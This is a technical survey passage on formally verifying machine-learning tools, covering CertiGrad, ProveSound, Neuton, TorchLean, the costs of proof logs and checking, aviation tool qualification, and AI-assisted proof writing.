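### Gradients proved correct in Lean

An early example, CertiGrad, trains models instead of explaining or verifying them. Selsam, Liang and Dill wrote it in Lean and described it in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error, using the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with each weight. A bug in the gradient code is hard to notice because noisy data or a badly chosen model can also make training go poorly.

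CertiGrad handles models that make random choices as they run, so each run gives only an estimate of the gradient. For a model g with weights θ, let X be the values that one run computes. The main theorem states that

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇ E[cost(g, X)],

where E is the average over the random choices and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. In words, the estimates that the program bprop returns are correct on average.

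Selsam and his co-authors use the function log(1 + eˣ) to show how a proof exposes a mistake. Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean applies the rules of differentiation and reduces the correctness claim to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which holds only at x = 0. The programmer can't finish the proof, but can read the correct derivative off the right-hand side. The researchers made two real mistakes of their own in code that stores and reuses intermediate results. They found both while trying to prove that this code gives the same answers as a simpler version.

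Most training time goes into multiplying matrices, which CertiGrad leaves to Eigen, an unverified C++ library. The researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits with CertiGrad and with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, using two processor cores for each. CertiGrad took 7% longer per pass through the data, and the error fell at the same rate. The researchers did not compare the two on GPUs.

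Bugs were still possible because an Eigen routine, or the C++ code that connects Eigen to Lean, could differ from the operation in the proof. The theorem is also about real numbers, and Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that running the program with floating-point numbers technically invalidates it.

A false axiom could also undermine the proof, since the researchers assumed standard facts about gradients and integrals instead of proving them. They warn that even the innocent-looking axiom "x/x = 1 for all x" allows a proof that 0 = 1:

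0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

Their first draft deliberately left out some conditions on integrals to save work. Adding them later required no changes to the program.

A wrong gradient usually does limited harm because it leads to a worse model, which the user can detect by measuring accuracy. Even in α,β-CROWN, which uses gradients to adjust the slopes of its bounding lines, a wrong gradient would only loosen the bounds, provided the slopes stayed between 0 and 1. A wrong bound is more dangerous because the user sees a successful proof.

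### Checking a verifier's rules automatically

ProveSound checks the rules that verifiers use to compute bounds. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) designed it for verifiers that work by bound propagation, which they call certifiers. The certifier's designer writes the rules one neuron at a time in a small language called ConstraintFlow. The rules for DeepPoly, a widely used certifier, take about 20 lines.

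For each neuron, DeepPoly stores the lowest and highest possible values, l and u, and two formulas, L and U, that bound the neuron's value from below and above in terms of other neurons. For a neuron that computes max(0, z), DeepPoly uses the bounds on the input z to set the neuron's own bounds.

| Bounds on z | New l | New u | New L | New U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l > 0 | l | u | z | z |
| u < 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
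| Anything else | 0 | u | 0 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

When l = −2 and u = 2, the formula in the bottom right corner becomes z/2 + 1, the line that bounded both neurons in the earlier α,β-CROWN example.

To check this formula, ProveSound asks an SMT solver, a program that decides formulas combining logic and arithmetic, for numbers that satisfy

l ≤ z ≤ u and max(0, z) > u(z − l)/(u − l).

No value of z satisfies the inequalities when l is negative and u is positive. If z is negative, the left side of the second inequality is 0 and the right side is at least 0, so the left side cannot be greater. If z is zero or more, the inequality simplifies to z > u, which contradicts z ≤ u. The solver derives this without help from the designer.

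The table follows the published listing, which doesn't correctly handle a z that is always exactly 0. Neither l > 0 nor u < 0 is true then, so the last row applies and its formula divides 0 by 0. In the paper's prose, the first two cases use l ≥ 0 and u ≤ 0, which avoids the problem.

Checking one neuron is enough because the bounds stay valid through any number of layers if every rule produces valid bounds from valid earlier ones. ProveSound therefore builds a small symbolic network that contains the neuron, its inputs and any neurons that appear in their formulas, with unknowns in place of all the numbers.

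ProveSound covers networks of any depth and layout, but the user has to set a maximum for the number of neurons in a layer and for the length of a formula. It leaves out smooth functions such as tanh, for which the solver's question may be undecidable. When a certifier repeatedly substitutes formulas back through the layers, as DeepPoly does, the designer has to supply a condition that holds at every step, and ProveSound checks it.

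Singh and colleagues checked seven existing certifiers (two of which share a specification), two modified ones, and two new designs. The times below are for the existing certifiers on a laptop processor.

| Operation | Time to verify its rule |
|---|---|
| max(0, z) | 0.5 to 1.5 seconds |
| Product of two neurons | 0.5 to 17 seconds |
| Weighted sum of up to 2,048 neurons | 25 seconds to 15 minutes |
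| Maximum of up to ten neurons | 4 seconds to 6 minutes |

The designer verifies each rule once, so the certifier's users don't have to wait for verification. The researchers also wrote 40 rules for five functions that existing certifiers did not support, and verified each rule in about five seconds or less.

The unsound designs that ProveSound caught contained random bugs that the researchers had inserted for the test, not mistakes from published certifiers. Finding a bug took between a fraction of a second and half an hour. The results suggest that ProveSound can detect design errors, but they don't show how often experts make them.

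ProveSound may be most useful for modified algorithms. Programmers often change a published algorithm to make it faster, and the original proof doesn't cover the change. One implementation of DeepPoly, for instance, reuses bounds from earlier layers instead of recalculating them. ProveSound verified a version of this shortcut in under three seconds per rule.

### From the proved rule to the running code

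The description that ProveSound checked in April 2025 could not run on a real network. *ConstraintFlow* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, left a compiler to future work. To get results, a user had to write the fast code by hand or use a library such as auto_LiRPA, which ProveSound does not check.

Code can still misapply a verified rule. ProveSound took 0.4 seconds to verify the rule that DeepPoly and CROWN share for average pooling. But the pooling mistake in auto_LiRPA, which implements CROWN, occurred because its code applied that rule to the wrong sets of neurons.

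Cordeiro and colleagues describe two acceptable ways to close such gaps: verify the program itself, or ensure that the guarantee for the idealised description also holds for the program. The developers of ProveSound have tried the second. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, present Neuton, a compiler that turns ConstraintFlow rules into Python code.

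A ConstraintFlow rule describes one neuron, but fast code processes a whole layer at once, using arrays with two or more dimensions. The rule doesn't specify the dimension along which to copy, multiply or add, so the compiler has to work it out. According to Singh and colleagues, a wrong choice "silently produces unsound results".

Neuton labels each array's dimensions by role, such as "neurons in the current layer", and uses the labels to align the arrays. It also replaces common sequences of operations with a single matrix multiplication and avoids storing large blocks of zeros. In tests with eight certifiers and 32 networks, its code was about as fast as hand-optimised libraries where those existed. Without the optimisations, the code was 30 times slower on average.

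The paper includes a proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the rules. Users still have to trust that the compiler's code follows the proved method and that the array libraries compute the results correctly. ProveSound's check also assumes exact real-number arithmetic, so rounding can still make a bound wrong.

### TorchLean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean library designed to keep a model, its mathematics and its verification in one place. The library's interface resembles that of PyTorch, the most common framework for building networks. It translates each supported model into a graph of basic operations, each precisely defined in Lean. It uses the same graph to run the model, compute gradients and bound outputs, so all three tasks rely on the same interpretation of the network.

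The same graph can work with different kinds of number. With real numbers it serves as the mathematical reference, with intervals it gives bounds, and with 32-bit floating-point numbers it describes what a computer would calculate, including every rounding step.

Lean's kernel does not support reasoning about a processor's floating-point numbers, so the researchers wrote their own bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. They proved that its core operations match a simpler description, "compute the exact result, then round", as long as no result overflows or is otherwise undefined.

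TorchLean can use Nvidia GPUs, but only by calling routines outside Lean. Lean has the types of these routines' inputs and outputs but no definition of what they compute, so no theorem covers their results. The paper states what is proved and what users have to accept without proof.

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Meaning of each supported operation and graph | Defined in Lean |
| Gradient of a whole graph | Proved, if the derivative rule for each operation is correct |
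| Interval bounds | Core method proved sound |
| Processor arithmetic matches the Lean model | Assumed or tested |
| GPU routines match the Lean definitions | Assumed or tested |
| External bounds on functions such as eˣ | Assumed |

The assumption about GPU routines is broad and includes the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which Szász and colleagues exploited for their backdoors.

Avoiding such assumptions makes computation much slower. In one experiment, George and colleagues searched for inputs at which a neural controller violates its stability condition. PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds, whereas TorchLean, with its bit-by-bit arithmetic, took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The ratio is only a rough guide, because PyTorch flagged nine of ten candidate inputs and TorchLean flagged seven.

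TorchLean's own verification methods are also weaker than those of the fast tools. On 30 problems about digit classifiers, its interval method proved none and its CROWN methods proved six. An external α-CROWN program proved 13, whether it ran on a CPU or a GPU. TorchLean can check the external program's results, much as Imarabou checks Marabou's proofs. Those results count as TorchLean results only after they pass this check.

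Even the results for the six problems marked as checked by Lean could be wrong because of a rounding error or a mistake in a translation script. The program that checked them used the processor's ordinary floating-point numbers, which the same paper lists as an assumption. A Python script had also translated the networks and properties into a format that Lean could read.

### A design error and a coding error

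The argument for proving only the algorithm is that the mathematics is most worth checking, because a design error affects every program that implements the method, however carefully it is written. The proof also adds nothing to the running time. Critics usually reply that the proof doesn't catch errors in the fast code. Two small examples show what each side gets right.

An example of a design error is forgetting the constant term in DeepPoly's upper line and writing uz/(u − l) instead of u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, the incorrect line is z/2. At z = 2, the neuron outputs 2, but the line gives an upper bound of 1.

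Take the two-neuron network from the α,β-CROWN example, but lower its constant so that m = 1.5 − a − b. The faulty line gives

a + b ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 = x₁ ≤ 1,

so the verifier reports that m is at least 0.5 and the prediction is robust. In fact, m is −0.5 at the input (1, 1). ProveSound would reject the faulty rule before anyone wrote the fast code, since z = 2 is a counterexample.

For the coding error, suppose the rule is correct but the program multiplies along the wrong dimension. Two neurons lie between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 10, and the next layer computes

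y₁ = h₁ + 2h₂, y₂ = 3h₁ + h₂.

The program should multiply each weight by the upper bound of the neuron it applies to. This gives 1 + 20 = 21 for y₁ and 3 + 10 = 13 for y₂. If it instead multiplies the first row of weights by 1 and the second by 10, it gets 3 and 40. The bound of 3 for y₁ is far too low, but the program doesn't crash, because the table of weights has as many rows as columns.

| Check | Missing constant | Wrong dimension |
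|---|---|---|
| ProveSound | Catches it | Misses it, because the rule has no dimensions |
| Neuton without ProveSound | Translates the faulty rule faithfully | Avoids it, if the compiler works as proved |
| A Lean proof of the bounding method | Catches it | Catches it in the Lean code, but not in a GPU routine |
| Comparing bounds with outputs for random inputs | Catches it easily | Catches it easily |

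The last row weakens the reply somewhat. About one random input in seven gives a negative m in the first example, and seven in eight break the bound on y₁ in the second. A developer who proves the rule and then runs the code on a few hundred random inputs would catch many coding errors with little effort. Random inputs are much less useful for finding errors that appear only with unusual settings, as the pooling mistake did, or that change a bound very slightly.

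Rounding causes errors of the latter kind, and DeepPoly's upper line has no margin for them at z = u, where it touches the neuron's graph. With l = −1 and u = 0.5, the line is z/3 + 1/3. A computer that kept only three decimal places would store both fractions as 0.333. At z = 0.5 it would compute a bound of 0.4995, just below the neuron's true output of 0.5. Real computers keep many more digits, but the same error can occur on a smaller scale.

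The known errors in real tools support the reply. The pooling mistake and the flaws in the Lipschitz tool that preceded the Dafny certifier were in the code, not the mathematics. PyXAI's tie-break bug is harder to classify, because the wrong threshold also appears in the formulas on Audemard's slides. These cases may understate how common design errors are, because authors usually prove a method on paper before they publish it, and the mistakes they catch at that stage go unrecorded.

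The errors a proof catches also depend on how much the algorithm's description includes. Murray's proof covers rounding because his method adds an explicit allowance for it, so the proof would expose a design that omitted the allowance. It would not reveal a bug in his Python code that applied the allowance to the wrong matrix.

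## How the cost is weighed across the cases

Developers give up more than speed to get a proof, and in several of the seven cases speed isn't the most important loss.

| Case | What somebody proved | What stays trusted | Running time | Scope given up | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyXAI | Nothing | The whole library | Nothing added | None | Mishandled ties |
| Coq explainer | The explanation algorithms | Monotonicity, feature ranges, extraction, compiler | Little added if the classifier is slow | Random forests, neural networks | None reported |
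| Proof logs for SAT solvers | The log checker | The translation of the model into logic | From less than solving to about 43 times as much | No explainer writes logs yet | None reported |
| α,β-CROWN | The method, on paper | All the code, and rounding | Nothing added | None | Wrong bounds for average pooling |
| Marabou with Imarabou | The core of the checker | Preprocessing, Imandra, the unproved part of the checker | About 2,100 times the C++ checker | Large networks, smooth functions | 77 faulty vectors, caught by the C++ checker |
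| Dafny certifier | The certifier's code | Dafny, three axioms, rounding in the network | Up to 19 hours once, then 8 ms per output | All but dense networks trained for the method | Three flaws in its unverified predecessor |
| CertiGrad, ProveSound, TorchLean | Gradients or bounding rules | Numerical libraries, and usually rounding | 7% for CertiGrad | Smooth functions, in ProveSound | Two coding mistakes in CertiGrad |

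The Coq explainer and the Dafny certifier both answer individual requests quickly, but neither can handle a random forest or a typical image classifier. Imarabou's developers attribute much of its slowness to data structures that made the proofs easier. With more work, somebody could verify a faster checker or a more general explainer, so a good part of the lost speed and scope comes from a shortage of labour rather than a limit on what people can prove.

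The last column doesn't rank the tools by quality, because some have had far more scrutiny than others. For example, α,β-CROWN has been tested on thousands of competition problems and on a benchmark designed to expose false proofs.

### Solving, logging and checking

If a fast tool writes a proof log and a separate program checks it, the total cost relative to solving alone is

R = (S + L + C) / S,

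where S is the time to solve the problem, L the extra time to write the log and C the time to check it. For Marabou on the collision-avoidance networks, L was about 0.06 × S and C about 0.34 × S, so R was about 1.4 with the unverified C++ checker. For the MaxSAT solver with VeriPB logs, the median figures give an R of about 44, almost all of it from checking.

Imarabou's ratio, R, is higher still, but its size is unclear from the published figures. Desmartin and colleagues report that Marabou solved 90 queries and wrote the proofs in about 0.92 seconds "overall", and that Imarabou took about 106 seconds per proof. R is at least 116 if 0.92 seconds is the average per query, and above 10,000 if it is the total for all 90.

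Whether a large R matters depends on how often the check runs. Suppose a bank wants proofs of 200 properties of a credit model before releasing it. If solving takes five minutes per property, logging adds 10%, and checking takes 40 times as long as solving, then R is 41.1, and the total time on one processor core grows from about 17 hours to 28.5 days. But the bank can check the logs in parallel, which would take under a day on a machine with 32 cores. That is a minor expense for a model that the bank releases twice a year.

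Now suppose the bank explains 100,000 decisions a day and wants a guarantee for each explanation. Assume the solver takes two seconds per decision and the ratios are the same as before.

| What the bank checks | Processor time per decision | Cores needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 s | 3 |
| Every answer from the solver | 82.2 s | 96 |
| Only the final answer, assumed to take 2% of the solving time | 3.6 s | 5 |
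| Every answer, with a checker assumed to take half as long as solving | 3.2 s | 4 |
| Every answer, but only for the 1% of decisions assumed to be disputed | 2.8 s | 4 |

The naive approach needs 32 times as many cores as no checking, but the bank has several ways to avoid it. Checking only the final answer keeps the full guarantee for an abductive explanation (AXp), because its certificate needs just one proof. Checking only disputed decisions takes less computation but leaves the other 99% of explanations without a guarantee. The bank doesn't have to store logs in that case, since it can rerun the solver with logging on when an applicant complains.

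Logging is worthwhile only if an answer is easier to check than to find, as in SAT solving. An explainer for monotonic classifiers can find a single explanation without searching, so a log would save no work, and the explainer's developers may as well prove the program itself correct.

### What a false assurance costs

The bank can look up the price of extra processors, but the benefit of a proof is harder to estimate because it depends on how many false assurances the tool would have given without one and how much harm each would have done.

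If a proof takes 30 months of work at $15,000 a month, it costs $450,000. If each wrong explanation costs a bank $500 in complaints and corrections, the proof has to prevent 900 wrong explanations to pay for itself. If a false "holds" from a verifier of aircraft controllers could lead to an accident costing $50 million, the proof would pay for itself by reducing the probability of that accident by 0.9 percentage points.

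Only errors that methods requiring less work would have missed should count towards the benefit of formal verification. PyXAI's tie-break bug probably wouldn't count, since a test on a forest of two trees could have exposed it. Rounding errors and bugs that appear only under rare combinations of settings are more likely to count.

A proof that the tool is correct also matters much more to a customer who downloads models from strangers than to a team that trains its own. The flaws in the Dafny certifier's unverified predecessor hardly mattered on ordinary networks, but they led to thousands of false certificates on a network whose weights had been deliberately altered.

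### Labour and changing code

Tobler and colleagues say that verifying a program's implementation takes about ten times as much effort as programming it. They cite a 2014 paper by Klein and colleagues about seL4, an operating-system kernel whose C code has a large correctness proof in Isabelle. Murray, one of the Dafny certifier's developers, co-authored that paper, so the estimate comes from direct experience. But it is twelve years old and is based on a kernel, not a machine-learning tool.

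The seL4 team's first account of the project, from 2009, helps explain the factor of ten. The team spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof. About nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, so the proof work specific to seL4 took about five times as much effort as the kernel. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years, or closer to three times as much.

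The amount of proof per line of code also varies. The seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 to one. CompCert, the verified C compiler, had about 42,000 lines of Coq in 2009, of which 14% defined the compiler's algorithms and 76% proved them correct, or between five and six lines of proof per line of code. One likely reason for the difference is that C code changes memory in place, while CompCert's passes are functional programs. An explainer written as a functional program should have a ratio closer to CompCert's.

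Line counts are a poor measure of labour when the prover finds proofs by itself. Desmartin and colleagues report that Imandra automatically proved all the lemmas about Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds, but the Farkas lemma needed hints from the user.

Some of the proof work also has to be redone when the code changes. After the seL4 team had finished the first part of its proof, it changed how the kernel handles replies to messages. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort. A verifier like α,β-CROWN, which its developers keep improving for an annual competition, would constantly need such re-verification.

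A proof checker can stay the same while the solver changes. For example, Marabou's developers shortened its proofs considerably without adding any new kind of step for a checker to handle. If a developer can formally verify only one component, the checker is usually the best choice. An explainer for monotonic classifiers is a reasonable exception, because the algorithm is short and has no obvious need for frequent changes.

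### An agreed specification

The labour is wasted if people disagree about what the tool should do, but for some systems they largely agree. Cordeiro and colleagues describe nine properties that the engineers of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance software wrote for its networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

An image classifier is harder to specify because it only has to work on images it could plausibly encounter, and nobody has a precise definition of those images. Developers usually substitute small regions around the training images. A verifier can prove that the classifier is robust within these regions, but not that the regions match the images it could plausibly encounter.

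People who agree on a property can still write it down incorrectly, and the VNN-LIB file format makes this easy. VNN-LIB can only express queries about whether some input satisfies a condition. To show that a property holds for *every* input, a user must therefore write its negation by hand, and a mistake in this step makes the verifier check a different property. VNN-LIB also can't express properties that involve two networks, such as whether a compressed model behaves like the original.

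Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users write shorter specifications, which their tools translate into the verifier's format. Users have to trust the translation, but it is probably less error-prone than writing thousands of lines by hand. Vehicle can also detect inputs of the wrong size before verification starts. A working group in the ONNX community is preparing a version of the network format for safety-related systems.

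Log checkers largely avoid these problems because everyone agrees on what it means for a formula to have no solution. PyXAI's developers and its auditors could disagree about whether an explanation should consist of values or conditions and still use the same SAT checker. This is another reason to start with the checker, although it leaves the translation from model to formula, which is the more disputable part of the tool, without a proof.

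### Tool qualification in aviation

In aviation, the evidence a developer must supply depends on the harm a tool could do. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sorts tools by their use, and its companion DO-330 (2011) sets out how to qualify them. Qualification levels range from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5, the lightest. Failures of Level A software can be catastrophic, while those of Level D software have only minor effects.

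| How the developer uses the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and the developer relies on it to omit other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error, and it replaces only the check that it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

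A tool that misses errors does harm only when the software already contains one, and a later test may still catch it, but a tool that inserts errors can make correct software faulty. The middle row covers cases where the developer has removed some of the other checks that might have caught the error.

A neural-network verifier that engineers use before release would normally belong in the middle row if they used its proofs to justify leaving out other tests, and in the bottom row otherwise. A compiler that turns a network into code for the aircraft belongs in the top row. An explainer that runs in the cockpit, or a certifier that checks each output in flight, would be airborne software rather than a tool and would have to meet DO-178C directly.

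Qualification is necessary only if nobody verifies the tool's output by other means. Proof logs therefore have a practical advantage. If a qualified checker confirms every answer, there is a good case that the solver doesn't need qualification. The developer could then switch to a faster solver and keep the checker's qualification evidence.

A formal proof can count as evidence for certification, but it doesn't replace the certification process. DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests, but they must justify that the method is sound. A developer who qualifies a formally verified tool must still define its intended use and show that it works in the environment where engineers will run it.

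CompCert shows how this can work in another regulated industry. In 2018, Kästner and colleagues described using its correctness proof to help qualify the compiler for control software in nuclear power plants. The proof doesn't cover every part of the compiler, so they needed further evidence for the rest.

Aviation's rules for machine learning are less settled. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a report on using formal methods to meet EASA's objectives. EASA's 2024 concept paper covers applications that assist people or work alongside them, but not more autonomous ones. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed provisions for trustworthy AI.

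SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have had a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. SAE's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether existing standards fit the usual way of developing machine-learning systems and outlined what a new standard would need. SAE's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) classifies AI techniques and expressly offers no guidance or safety objectives.

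The committee's main standard is meant to cover how developers build and assure systems that contain machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the US aviation authority, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE lists a target of June 2027 for the standard's supporting information and for an analysis of its gaps for reinforcement learning. DO-330 applies to software tools in general and predates today's neural-network verifiers, so a developer qualifying one must work out much of the argument without a specific precedent.

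### Proofs and code written by AI

AI systems can now do some of the laborious work of writing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a machine-checked proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The tasks were not identical across languages, but Dafny probably led partly because its automatic solver fills in many proof steps.

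The task is harder when a model must also write the specification. Ye and colleagues tested this in *VERINA* (2025) with 189 programming tasks in Lean. In their first published results, the best model wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a correct and complete specification for 51.0%, and a valid proof for only 3.6%, with one attempt at each. These models are more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what current systems can do. But the tasks in both benchmarks are much smaller than building a verified explainer.

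Lean rejects a faulty proof, so the developer loses only time. But a faulty specification can pass unnoticed, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

*CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) describes a larger example from a neighbouring field, a verified checker for limits on how long programs run. As in Imarabou, an unproved program searches for a certificate containing Farkas multipliers, and a proved program checks it. The checker calculates only with integers, which avoids both rounding errors and fractions.

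For a simple loop, the certificate needs little more than a quantity that falls in every round. One of Dall'Olio's examples continues while i is below 13, and each round adds 2 to i. The quantity 13 − i is positive whenever the loop continues, and it falls by 2 each time. If i starts at 0, the loop can run at most seven times. The unproved program has to find a suitable quantity, and the checker then only has to confirm these facts about it.

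The development has about 11,000 lines of Lean and 499 theorems. By Dall'Olio's account, he devised the framework and wrote the original manuscript. In November 2026 he asked Anthropic's Claude to review and improve the work. Claude wrote 15 of the Lean modules, including the checker, and corrected several statements in the paper. Lean's kernel checked every proof, and the theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

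Users still have to trust several things that no proof covers. The program that reads certificate files is unverified, as is Lean's compiler. The description of the C program must also match the program itself, and a limit on the number of steps limits running time only if the assumed time for each step is right.

A person who reviews AI-written work of this kind can skip the proofs but has to read the definitions. The checker translates a simplified form of C into its own language, and for programs without jumps, the paper *defines* the meaning of the C program as the meaning of its translation. If the translation misrepresented a C statement, the theorem would still be true but would describe a different program. For programs with jumps, such as "break" and "return", the paper defines the meaning separately and proves that the translation respects it.

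*CrossCheck I* is a single example and contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how much labour Claude saved or how often such attempts would fail. But it and the Rust log checker that AI agents built and verified in 2026 show that AI systems can contribute substantial parts of a verified checker.

Making proofs easier to produce mainly saves labour, including the work of redoing a proof when the code changes. It could also recover some of the lost speed, because developers who can get harder proofs from an AI system have less reason to choose slow code that is easier to verify. The AI-built Rust checker supports this, since it ran faster than an established verified checker.

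AI assistance does little about the slowness of exact fractions or differences in the order in which graphics processors add numbers, and it doesn't settle what an explanation should contain. It may even make bugs in the proof assistant's kernel a greater concern, because an AI agent that tries thousands of variants until Lean accepts one could trigger a bug like those of July 2026 by chance. Checking the finished proof with a second, independently written kernel would reduce that risk with little extra work.
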